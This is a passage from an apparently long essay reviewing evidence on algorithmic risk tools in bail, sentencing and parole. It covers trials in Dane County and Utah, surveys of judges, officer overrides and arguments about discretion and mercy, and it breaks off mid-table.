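No defendant in the trial had bail set by the tool alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still put limits on how well the tool would have done alone, because using it that way could have changed the results only in cases where it and the commissioner disagreed.

Take the cases with the score withheld. In 195 of them the commissioner granted a signature bond and the tool would have required cash. The records show how those people behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that police arrested a quarter of them again, or 49, and not the other 146. In another 89 cases the commissioner required cash and the tool would not have. Nobody knows how those 89 would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researcher tries both extremes:

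| If the 89 had received signature bonds | Extra needless cash bail under the tool | Extra missed rearrests under the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None would have been arrested again | 146 − 89 = 57 | −49 |
| All would have been arrested again | 146 | 89 − 49 = 40 |

The tool results in needless cash bail more often at both extremes, but whether it misses more or fewer rearrests depends on the 89. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Needless cash bail was substantially more common under the tool alone, while the estimates of missed rearrests were generally too uncertain to show whether the tool missed more or fewer.

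To say which side did better overall, someone has to decide how bad one error is compared with the other. Let *w* be the harm of needless cash bail when the harm of a missed rearrest is 1. Then

total harm = missed rearrests + *w* × needless cash bail

The first row of the table is the tool's best case. Even there, the tool does 57*w* − 49 more harm than the commissioner, so the commissioner does less harm whenever *w* is above 0.86. Using the real data and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the commissioner is clearly better if demanding cash from a harmless person is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who gets arrested again.

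Below that weight the result is ambiguous. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it sounds. In the example, even if needless cash bail counts for nothing, the tool might miss 49 fewer rearrests or 40 more, and no choice of *w* can determine which.

Is 1.78 a reasonable weight? If a defendant's risk of a new arrest is *p*, a signature bond does expected harm of *p* and cash bail does (1 − *p*)*w*. Cash bail is the better choice only when

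*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

At a weight of 1.78, cash bail is justified only when the risk is above 64 per cent. About a quarter of defendants in the group had a new arrest, so few can have been that risky, and anyone who accepts the weight should want very little cash bail. Someone who would demand cash at a risk of 25 per cent is using a weight of one third.

With a single weight for needless bail, the trial also can't distinguish mercy from general leniency. Finding $300 may be a nuisance for one defendant and mean weeks in jail for another. A commissioner might give needless bail more weight for the second defendant out of mercy, or a high weight for every defendant out of general leniency.

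Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the commissioner with Llama 3, an open-source large language model. They gave it the same facts that the PSA uses and had it choose between cash bail and release. It chose cash bail needlessly much more often than the commissioners did, in every group of defendants, without clearly missing fewer rearrests. Llama 3 is well behind current models, but a better one would still have had only those few facts. Llama 3 may also have ranked defendants reasonably well but been too strict.

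Finally, the researchers looked for cases in which a commissioner should follow the PSA. They found such cases only when the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, and even then the benefit was tiny.

### Why the Dane County and large-city results differ

In the mid-Atlantic city, 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. In Dane County, the algorithm did worse than the commissioners at avoiding needless bail and was never clearly better overall. Much of the contradiction comes from which version of the algorithm each study used. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the tool as the county had set it up, including its cut-off, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off so that it released as many people as the judge did.

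The invented court shows how much this matters. Its tool recommends releasing 60 of 100 defendants. Judge Adams, who ranks defendants just as the tool does, releases 80. Judge Brooks also releases 80 but favours the young:

| Who decides | Released | Misconduct among those released | Needlessly detained | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at its own cut-off | 60 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Judge Adams, or the tool at 80 releases | 80 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
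| Judge Brooks | 80 | 14 | 12 | 26 |

Brooks does better than the tool by the Dane County method, making 26 errors to its 30. He does worse by the large-city method, because an algorithm releasing 80 people would have made only 22 errors. Both results are correct, because Brooks is worse than the tool at ranking defendants, but the tool's cut-off is so strict that he does less harm overall if needless detention and misconduct count equally. If needless detention counts for less than two thirds as much as misconduct, the tool does less harm, even at its own cut-off.

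Dane County met the conditions for this kind of reversal. The tool would have required cash from about 36 per cent of defendants, while the commissioners required it from about 25 per cent. They could therefore have avoided needless bail just by being more lenient, even if they were bad at telling defendants apart. In the city, judges detained slightly more people than the tool recommended, so they did not have this advantage.

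The difference in method doesn't prove that the two courts were alike in other respects. Nobody has reported how the Dane County tool would have performed with its cut-off moved to match the commissioners' 25 per cent. It might have gained little, since its scores seem to have separated defendants poorly there. The commissioners may also have had better information. They heard a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the defendant, while the city's judges mostly decided from a written report before the hearing began. The trial did not vary the hearing, so it can't show whether the arguments helped.

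### A second trial in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges were far harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges made the first bail decision alone at a computer. They saw the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and they could look up criminal records. In a random half of cases, they also saw the PSA.

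Judges demanded cash in about 82 per cent of cases without the tool and about 76 per cent with it. Even when they saw a recommendation to release without cash, they demanded cash 72 per cent of the time. Judges overrode the tool harshly in 46.1 per cent of all the cases in which they saw it, and leniently in only 5.6 per cent.

These judges never saw a defendant, so demeanour, remorse and courtroom pleading can't explain any of their overrides. Commissioners in Dane County met people face to face and were kinder, but the meetings may not be the reason. The counties also differed in local habits and in how strict their tools were, and the mid-Atlantic judges were harsh despite a brief video hearing.

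In Utah, judges' overrides seem to have reflected some real differences in risk, in both directions. When judges saw a recommendation to release and followed it, police made a new arrest within two years in 11.8 per cent of cases, compared with 14.8 per cent when judges demanded cash against the recommendation. Among people the tool would not have released without cash, the rate was 15.9 per cent for those whom judges released anyway and 23.9 per cent for the rest. Judges may have picked up these differences from the scores themselves, since a recommendation covers a range of scores. Imai and colleagues also caution that these raw rates don't show what would have happened under the other decision.

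Their paper also addresses a weakness in the Dane County measure, which treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not prevent the arrest. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types by whether they would be arrested again under each decision. "Safe" defendants would not be arrested under either, and "hopeless" defendants would be arrested under both. "Preventable" defendants would be arrested only if released on a signature bond. "Backlash" defendants would be arrested only if given cash bail, perhaps because being jailed made them lose a job.

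No one can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant receives only one decision. The researchers instead estimate average results for the whole group by comparing similar cases, using criminal records and the text of police accounts. They then test whether judges do better with or without the tool under many different assumptions about the harm of cash bail, the harm of a new arrest, and the regret over a decision that turns out to have been unnecessary.

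The answer changes with the assumptions. When cash bail is treated as more harmful, judges with the tool do better in more of the comparisons, because the tool made them more lenient. In Dane County, treating needless bail as more harmful favoured the commissioner over the tool, because there the commissioner was more lenient. In both places, a strong dislike of needless bail favours whichever side demands less bail. That preference can be humane and well reasoned, but it doesn't show who understands defendants better.

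### Predictions by people who aren't judges

Experiments with hypothetical cases give researchers more control. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 Americans online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was right 68 per cent of the time, and answered again.

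The advice changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6 per cent. Participants moved towards the advice in 340 of those and away from it in the other 50. They had already agreed with the program in most cases, so the share of disagreements that the advice resolved, about 20 per cent, is a better guide to its influence. Showing the score reduced disagreements by about 19 per cent in Dane County and about 10 per cent in Utah. The experiments differ too much for the match with Dane County to mean much, but judges and lay people both seem to keep most of their first opinions.

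Accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, so participants would have done better by copying the program. They also became more confident when it agreed with them. A tool could likewise make a judge more confident in a decision without improving it.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that participants responded more to reassuring advice than to alarming advice, with 260 changes towards predicting no new crime and 130 the other way. They had expected this because of the presumption of innocence. But participants started out more pessimistic than the program, so they had more room to move in the lenient direction:

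| Disagreement with the program | Before advice | After advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant predicted a new crime, program did not | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |
| Program predicted a new crime, participant did not | 309 | 229 | 26% |

When the advice disagreed with people's own judgment, they were more likely to follow it if it was alarming. The experiment used only 50 defendants, so either pattern could partly reflect which cases were chosen, and the reported difference becomes statistically weak once the analysis allows for that. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that people lean towards mercy when a computer's advice is lenient.

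In a second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had committed another crime. This made no visible difference to how they used the advice, though each version of the study had only 20 people. In a third, paying people for correct answers, or for avoiding one kind of mistake, didn't make them follow the advice more, but paying them to follow it did. The mid-Atlantic judges who followed detention recommendations just before an election may have been responding to a similar incentive, votes rather than money.

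Ben Green and Yiling Chen found more benefit from advice in a 2019 experiment, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimates predicted better than those who didn't, though still worse than the algorithm. They also made fewer false alarms about both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, the advice affected predictions differently by race. The way people use a tool can thus add to a racial disparity, even if everyone sees the same kind of score.

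### What lay participants cannot show

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately chose lay people as participants. Judges differ in their experience of risk tools, the kinds of cases they handle and local attitudes to bail, and any of these could distort a comparison. But removing these influences also removes much of what might explain a judge's overrides.

The biggest omission is that participants predicted crimes but did not decide whether anyone went to jail. The researchers designed the task that way because people's differing attitudes to punishment would otherwise have affected their answers. The experiment therefore can't measure mercy, only how people take advice. Lay people rejected most advice they disagreed with even though they had no one to spare and no career to protect, so a judge's refusal to follow a tool isn't in itself a sign of compassion or prejudice.

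Experiments with lay people may also overstate how well humans judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants usually get a few relevant facts in the same order every time, while a judge has to pick them out of police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's appearance. Some studies also told participants after each answer whether it was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback explains why lay people matched COMPAS in one well-known experiment, although feedback had no clear effect on the predictions Grgić-Hlača and colleagues collected.

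Experiments with professionals have their own difficulties, but they suggest that many judges simplify. In a 2001 study by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule using just two facts best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. Under such a rule, one fact can decide the case regardless of everything else in the file. A judge who decides this way may be consistent and may even predict well, but isn't giving a person's whole life the close attention Nussbaum has in mind.

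### Modest effects overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude, partly from the Dane County trial, that risk tools have had at most modest effects. They also find little sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice without thinking, and cite the fading influence of Virginia's tool.

Other studies have found some larger effects, but their evidence is weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which the use of tools was associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and lower reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would take a court from jailing 50 per cent of defendants to jailing about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so some of those courts may have become more lenient for other reasons.

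Dyevre and Shahvaroughi don't think the evidence can show whether better tools would have larger effects, or why some judges use advice better than others. Their review also leaves out Utah and Kentucky, where recommendations raised the rate of release without money bail by around five percentage points. In both places the tool recommended more leniency to harsh judges. Virginia's tool did the same, but incarceration there did not fall.

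## What judges and officers say about their overrides

Court data rarely include a judge's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, so some researchers have asked judges directly. The judges mentioned a mix of concern for the defendant, distrust of the tool, local habit and fear of blame. Probation, parole and detention officers use similar tools and often have to log a reason when they override one, which lets researchers compare the reasons with what happened next.

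Brandon Garrett and John Monahan sent the survey for *Judging Risk* to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, and 85 replied anonymously. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who held bail hearings in four large urban counties and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of those counties. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania, including 15 judges from five counties, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020.

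A judge's stated reason may be sincere, but it may also be what the judge thinks a researcher should hear, as perhaps happened with the question about race in the mid-Atlantic survey. The judge may also have worked out the reason after making the decision. A judge swayed by a defendant's tidy hair, for example, probably couldn't report it. Nine of Pruss's 15 judges said that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

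### How much judges say they use the tools

Eight in ten Virginia judges accepted the idea behind their tool, that the sentence for a drug or property crime should reflect the offender's risk of committing another crime as well as the seriousness of the current one. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and another third said they usually did. About a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge who paid the worksheets little attention added, "I also don't go to psychics." According to Prison Policy Initiative, only 29 per cent of the judges were "very familiar" with the tool, and 22 per cent were slightly familiar with it at best.

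Sentencing records loosely fit these answers. In 2016, 42 per cent of low-risk defendants got an alternative punishment, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Judges were treating the two groups differently, though a judge who looked only at criminal records would have done so too. Individual judges gave alternatives to between 7 and 85 per cent of their low-risk defendants, but small caseloads will have exaggerated this range.

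In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with bail risk scores, but 79 per cent said they always or often decided in line with them. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 per cent regularly follow scores that they don't regularly agree with.

### Mercy or distrust of the score

About half of the judges Pruss interviewed worried that the tool ignored defendants' humanity. One feared losing the ability to "see the humanity of the people in front of me". But judges mostly raised such concerns only when Pruss probed for them. Pruss had added questions about this after consulting two members of a group that campaigns against life imprisonment, one of whom had been in prison. The judges were interested in personal facts such as whether the defendant had a job, used drugs or was becoming more violent. These facts all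 bear on risk, so a judge who looks closely at a defendant's life is not necessarily being merciful.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. He had a high risk score, and pretrial staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring if he was released. She rejected the recommendation because his score came from a long criminal record. She explained this lenient override as a correction to an exaggerated risk, though it might look like mercy.

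Judge Garcia also rejected scores that she thought were too low, particularly when the defendant had a gun with an extended magazine. Months after she said this in an interview, Esthappan saw her detain a man in such a case despite his low score. She told the court that the charge outweighed it. But in both examples she gave the current charge more weight than the record, a habit that led New York judges to misjudge risk. This habit seems to be common in gun cases. Garrett and Monahan describe a journalist's 2016 review of more than 1,500 Chicago cases, in which judges set bail for 98 per cent of people charged with gun possession, although the tool called for it in about 5 per cent of those cases.

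Some judges distrusted the scores because they might be biased. One of Esthappan's interviewees worried that the tool gave too much weight to unemployment and a lack of schooling, which are more common in some groups without making their members dangerous. Others thought that old criminal records could be a proxy for race or poverty. A judge who discounts a score for these reasons is trying to be accurate and fair, but the override could look the same in the data as one made out of sympathy. Trust also depended on personal contact. Judges were more sceptical in the Southern county, where they hardly knew the officers who prepared the scores.

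### Habit and a shortage of treatment

Pennsylvania's tool prints the words "Additional Information" on a form when a defendant's risk is low or high, to suggest that the judge order a background report. It does not recommend a sentence. Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Several judges didn't know where on the form to look. One couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

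Pruss attributes judges' disregard of the tool mainly to local practice and poor communication. Some judges were already in the habit of ordering a report in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never. The state sentencing commission's own analysis supports their account, since judges ordered reports about as often after the tool arrived as before. One judge, however, gave a humane reason for ignoring the tool, saying that waiting for a report could keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks.

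In Virginia, three quarters of surveyed judges said they would sentence differently if more treatment and other alternatives were available. One reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview. Garrett and Monahan checked the judges' explanation against local data and found that judges used alternatives to jail more often where there were more treatment services. Places that pay for treatment may also have more lenient judges, which could explain some of this pattern. Still, few of the reasons judges give have this much support from records.

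The survey also suggests that some harsh overrides rest on weak reasons, since judges probably don't feel strongly about a decision they would change if they had to spend a few minutes explaining it in writing. Six in ten thought that judges would grant more alternatives if they had to explain in writing why they had refused one to a low-risk defendant. Two thirds opposed the idea, some because of the paperwork, which one judge estimated at three to ten minutes a case.

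### Fear of the newspaper

Judges in the Southern county that Esthappan studied talked about a rule, named after the local paper, against making any decision that might appear in it the next day. Another judge described releasing a defendant who then hurts someone as "your worst nightmare".

Judges also used scores as cover, as Albright's account of Kentucky would predict. One admitted that he sometimes cited the score to justify releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up. This is more believable than most of what judges say about themselves, because it doesn't flatter him much. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often opened by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

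Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. The interviews provide better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that they do so to justify harshness. One judge cited scores to victims to defend leniency, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study doesn't systematically measure the effect on releases.

### Officers who advise the judge

Unlike judges, officers advise a court or decide how closely to supervise someone, and a superior may have to approve their overrides. Their records are still useful because they usually contain more explanation than a bail file.

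Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in bail decisions, most of them staff of pretrial agencies. In Virginia, officers calculate a defendant's score and may advise the judge to depart from the tool's recommendation. They must write a short justification each time, and are supposed to advise a departure in no more than 15 per cent of cases. Some officers get around the limit by adding comments to the report without recording an override.

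One officer said that a homeless daily heroin user with no family would end up back in jail or dead if released. Here, concern for the defendant leads to a harsh override. Another officer always opposed releasing defendants charged with rape so that nobody could blame the agency, and preferred to "let the judge override me". A judge who releases such a defendant may be rejecting advice given mainly to avoid blame.

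Officers can also change the recommendation without overriding it. One officer told Riley that in borderline cases he or she would "play with" the answers about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. A judge who follows the tool may therefore be following an officer's discretion, which override counts don't include.

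### Federal supervision

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people whom federal courts had placed under supervision in the community. A 15-item tool assigns each person to one of four risk levels, and officers can change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so for 10.6 per cent of people, and about 99 per cent of the changes were harsh. The table gives the AUC for predicting a new arrest within two years, first with the tool's levels and then with the officers', among the people whose level changed:

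| Type of override | People | Harsh | AUC before | AUC after | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 68.1% | 14.2% |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 98% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 99% | 0.67 | 0.56 | 54.2% | 24.7% |
| *Everyone assessed* | 259,571 | | | | 35.2% | 34.5% |

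Much of the loss of accuracy came from a policy that let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers put 93 per cent of the people they overrode under this policy at the highest level, so the ratings did little to distinguish higher-risk people in this group from lower-risk ones. Overrides based on an officer's own judgment reduced accuracy much less.

Officers' written reasons help explain the loss. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were things the tool had already measured, such as drug problems and criminal history, so officers were counting them twice. Some other reasons concerned workload rather than risk, such as the extra time an officer spends on a person on electronic monitoring.

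White people were over-represented among those whom officers moved to a higher level, mainly because of the sex offence policy. This doesn't establish bias against them, because the figures don't compare people who started at the same level, and officers can't raise anyone already at the highest level.

The accuracy results also don't account for the possibility that closer supervision prevents crime. If it does, someone an officer rightly moved to a higher level may stay out of trouble because of it, and the override will look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the overridden levels. But both sets of levels describe the same people and arrests, so the rates would match whether or not supervision prevented crime.

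Harshness alone doesn't explain why overrides reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2018 Canadian study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent in which overrides also reduced accuracy, although 144 of the 237 were lenient.

### Parole in Georgia

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, reach a more favourable view of harsh overrides. They examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. Officers overrode the tool for 26 per cent of them, with 941 harsh overrides and 1,254 lenient ones, so about 43 per cent were harsh. (One of the paper's tables reverses the two totals, but its averages fit this version.)

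After a harsh override, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than similar people whose officers had followed the tool. Lenient overrides made no clear difference to arrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers identified people who would benefit from closer supervision and saved effort elsewhere without increasing crime.

People whom federal officers moved to higher risk levels were also arrested less often than those levels implied, and Cohen and colleagues took that as a sign of poor prediction. Either interpretation could apply in Georgia. The parolees whom officers moved up there had more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer felony arrests overall, so they may have been safer to begin with. Assamidanov and Powell control for such differences and say that officers were assigned to parolees at random.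 But their main calculation compares parolees who received overrides with those who didn't, and officers chose whom to override. The paper doesn't report an AUC before and after the overrides, so we can't tell from it whether officers predicted better than the tool.

Black people made up 65 per cent of those who received harsh overrides, compared with 57 per cent of those whose officers followed the tool. The data include only Black and white parolees. These are raw shares, so differences in criminal history could explain some of the gap.

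### A tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool to advise officers on whom to detain. *The Human Factor* (Koulish, 2019) analysed 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and concluded that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool. *Punishing With Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. In June 2017 the agency removed the recommendation to release. The Department of Homeland Security said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement (Defense One, 2018).

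After the change, officers could still override the tool to release someone, but no override could be harsh, because detaining a person the old version would have recommended releasing now counted as agreeing with the tool. The share of harsh overrides therefore fell to zero without officers becoming more lenient.

ICE officers rarely overrode the tool to release someone. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, about 3 per cent, according to HSToday's account of an inspector general's report. In 71 per cent of a sample of 266 such cases, staff had not recorded a sufficient justification. Some of those releases may have been careless and others merciful. The totals don't show how the released people behaved or whether officers favoured particular groups, so they can't be used to judge accuracy or racial bias.

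### Overrides that narrowed a racial gap

Overrides can also narrow racial gaps, as one study of child welfare found. Pruss describes the 2022 study, in which Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined Pennsylvania staff who decide which reports of child neglect to pursue. The staff's decisions produced a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have, because the staff considered each family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. Riley cites research by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which caseworkers' overrides improved accuracy.

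These workers seem to have known where their algorithm was weak and corrected for it, though a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a smaller unwarranted disparity. Some of the judges Esthappan interviewed said they make similar corrections for old convictions and unemployment. In Kentucky, however, judges were more likely to override a recommendation for leniency when the defendant was Black.

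## What the evidence implies for the value of discretion

The Pennsylvania child welfare workers seem to have used overrides to correct an algorithm's weaknesses, while Kentucky judges' overrides widened a racial gap. Proposals range from requiring judges to follow the tool to letting them override it almost freely. A rule that works for bail may be wrong for sentencing, where judges have more aims.

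### Binding judges to the tool

The case for binding bail judges to algorithms rests on bias and noise in judges' decisions. Cass Sunstein makes this case in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He attributes judges' poor predictions to biases that persist despite training and experience, such as giving too much weight to the current charge or to an untidy booking photograph. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), he also argues that algorithms eliminate noise and, to that extent, prevent unequal treatment.

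Discretion allows a lot of unequal treatment. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of New York City's bail judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. A binding rule would end such differences within a city, though not between counties that choose different cut-offs.

In his lecture, Sunstein doesn't call for taking bail decisions away from judges. He says that algorithms usually outperform people by a modest margin, can't predict what will happen in an individual case, and may lack local knowledge that a person has. A more limited proposal would bind judges to the algorithm only when the predicted risk is very high or very low. In Rambachan's simulation, letting the algorithm decide those cases never did worse than leaving them to judges.

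All of this evidence concerns bail, where the law gives judges one or two aims that researchers can measure. Sentencing judges also have to decide what an offender deserves, and no later event shows whether they decided correctly. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that the outcomes that algorithms predict often represent judges' goals poorly. They also cite evidence that sentencing judges are weak forecasters. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend. The correlation between their predictions and what had happened 20 years later was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Their weak forecasting is a good reason to give sentencing judges a forecast, but it doesn't justify letting the forecast set the sentence.

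Even at bail, requiring judges to follow a tool means requiring them to accept its cut-off. That would have meant slightly more releases and less misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city, but cash bail for many more people in Dane County. A county that wants better predictions without more severity has to choose a suitable cut-off before requiring judges to follow the tool.

Strict rules can also shift discretion to someone else. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, describes this shift under mandatory minimum sentences, which many on the left supported in the hope of reducing racial disparities. Prosecutors could still choose the charge, and the odds of facing one with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. In 2004 the United States Sentencing Commission concluded that mandatory minimums and sentencing guidelines together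 had hurt Black offenders more than the factors judges used to consider did. A binding bail tool would give more power to the officers who fill in the form, and some of them already adjust the answers.

### Value choices inside the tools

Binding judges to a tool's recommendations would also give more power to whoever decided what the tool should predict. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that tools contain value judgments that courts rarely question. One of the most important is using rearrest as a measure of reoffending.

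Suppose 30 out of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, and police arrest 20 of them in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. A tool that rates people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky will look accurate when researchers check it against arrests. A tool that rates both groups the same will look less accurate, even though both groups offend equally often. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore reject the common claim that making a tool fairer must make its predictions worse. Some of the accuracy a fairer tool loses may only be accuracy in predicting whom the police will arrest.

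They also estimate from the Broward County data that COMPAS scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher for Black defendants than for other people with the same recorded characteristics, and 5 to 9 per cent higher for Hispanic defendants. Common prediction models trained on the data made the racial bias worse. But these figures isolate the effect of race only if the data include everything else that influenced the scores, which is hard to check for a commercial tool with a secret formula.

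The argument about rearrest doesn't depend on those estimates. It applies less to bail tools that predict missed court dates, because those depend less on the police. It also doesn't show that judges would do better alone, because they read the same arrest records. Ludwig and Mullainathan think that a well-regulated algorithm's faults are easier to diagnose and fix than a human's. That is probably true, but until someone fixes them, binding judges to the tool would apply the same faults to every defendant.

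### Leaving room for what rules miss

The law professor Rachel Barkow defends discretion because no one can write a rule for every case. In *The Ascent of the Administrative State and the Demise of Mercy* (2008), she argues that administrative law, along with a punitive political climate, helps explain the decline of mercy in American criminal law. Administrative law governs how agencies use their powers, and in her view it has taught lawyers to regard unreviewable discretion as lawless. That attitude makes sense for housing subsidies or pollution limits, where officials might reward their friends, but it also makes people suspicious of pardons and of juries that acquit against the evidence.

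*The Death of Mercy*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Barkow's article, reports that President Nixon granted 36 per cent of clemency petitions and the first President Bush granted 5 per cent. Barkow concludes that procedures that specify when officials should be merciful would defeat the purpose of mercy, which is to account for human factors that nobody can anticipate.

Her examples are pardons and juries, but the argument can apply to bail. In Harris County, a magistrate gave a personal bond to a man who had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Few committees would think to write an exception for that. But if judges used their discretion mainly for unforeseen cases, overrides would be fairly rare. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of those cases can't have been unforeseen.

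The argument is stronger at sentencing. Hessick (2026), in *Equality and Justice*, compares a speed limit of 65 miles an hour with a ban on driving unreasonably fast for the traffic and weather. The limit is clear and easy to enforce evenly, but the flexible standard fits the circumstances better. Hessick favours flexible standards for sentencing because the relevant facts seldom recur in the same combination. Stephen Breyer, the main drafter of the federal sentencing guidelines, conceded that "the number of possible relevant distinctions is endless". Any finite set of rules will therefore punish some people more than they deserve and others less.

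Hessick's argument depends on punishment being proportionate to what the offender deserves, so it doesn't apply to bail. In bail decisions, the details of a defendant's life matter mainly as evidence of whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble.

### Mercy for some

Leniency that depends on the judge is unfair to the people who don't get it. The legal scholar Dan Markel made this objection to mercy at sentencing in his 2004 article *Against Mercy*. In a passage that Hessick quotes, he argues that the law should give everyone the same liberties, and doubts that "granting mercy to some offenders but not to others" can serve that ideal.

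Markel accepted leniency for reasons related to how serious the crime was or the offender's choice to commit it, but he called that justice rather than mercy. He objected to leniency without such a reason, so the medal in *Mercy in Context* would not have persuaded him to shorten the murderer's sentence. If a medal could shorten it, an equally guilty woman without one would still serve all fifty years, and so would a decorated woman whose judge was unmoved by military service.

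Two defendants with equally sad histories may also get different sentences because one was lucky enough to have a better lawyer. *Equality in Sentencing Mitigation* (Meixner, 2025) finds that an additional 1,000 words about a defendant's personal circumstances predict a sentence about 13 per cent shorter. Lawyers may write more when there is more to say, so the extra words may not explain the whole reduction. But the paper also finds that lawyers differ greatly in how effectively they present such material.

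In an unfinished manuscript, Markel distinguished discriminatory decisions from arbitrary ones, such as those based on a defendant's name, and from random ones, such as those made by tossing a coin. Hessick replies that judicial discretion is meant to be flexible, not random, and that a judge who tosses a coin isn't exercising discretion. This is a fair defence of discretion as an institution, but it does less for individual defendants, such as the teenager in Louisiana whose sentence was longer because a football team lost.

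A weakness of Markel's principle is that a court could satisfy it by being equally harsh to everyone. *When Mercy Discriminates* objects that attempts to equalize sentences have given more people severe punishments instead of extending leniency to more people. Refusing to shorten the decorated soldier's sentence wouldn't help anyone else. But this objection answers complaints about inconsistency better than complaints about discrimination. If a judge denies someone leniency because of race, that person has a complaint even if nobody was entitled to leniency.

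Markel and Hessick are closer on sentencing procedure than their disagreement suggests. Both criticize systems in which judges need not explain their sentences and higher courts do not meaningfully review them. Markel preferred mandatory guidelines, but he thought the current federal system acceptable under the Constitution. It lets judges depart from the guidelines if they give reasons that an appeal court can examine. Hessick would rather not set detailed rules in advance. She points to countries such as Australia and New Zealand, where appeal decisions have gradually established which reasons count.

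The equality objection is stronger at bail because judges have fewer lawful reasons to treat people differently. An unconvicted defendant may lose a job or a home because a stricter judge was on duty.

### Writing leniency into the rule

One way to meet the equality objection without giving up leniency is to offer it to everyone in a category. Take an invented county whose bail tool adds points for youth. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 4 or more out of 6. Judge Hale and Judge Ives share 200 defendants under 23 equally by rota, so each sees the same mix:

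| Score | Defendants under 23 | Would commit misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 80 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 | 14 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 |

Ives always follows the tool. Hale thinks jail is bad for young people and also releases those who score 4 or 5. The county could leave the judges free to do this, or it could write a higher cut-off for defendants under 23 and require both judges to follow it:

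| Policy for defendants under 23 | Released | Misconduct | Does the judge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain at 4 or more, no overrides | 80 | 8 | No |
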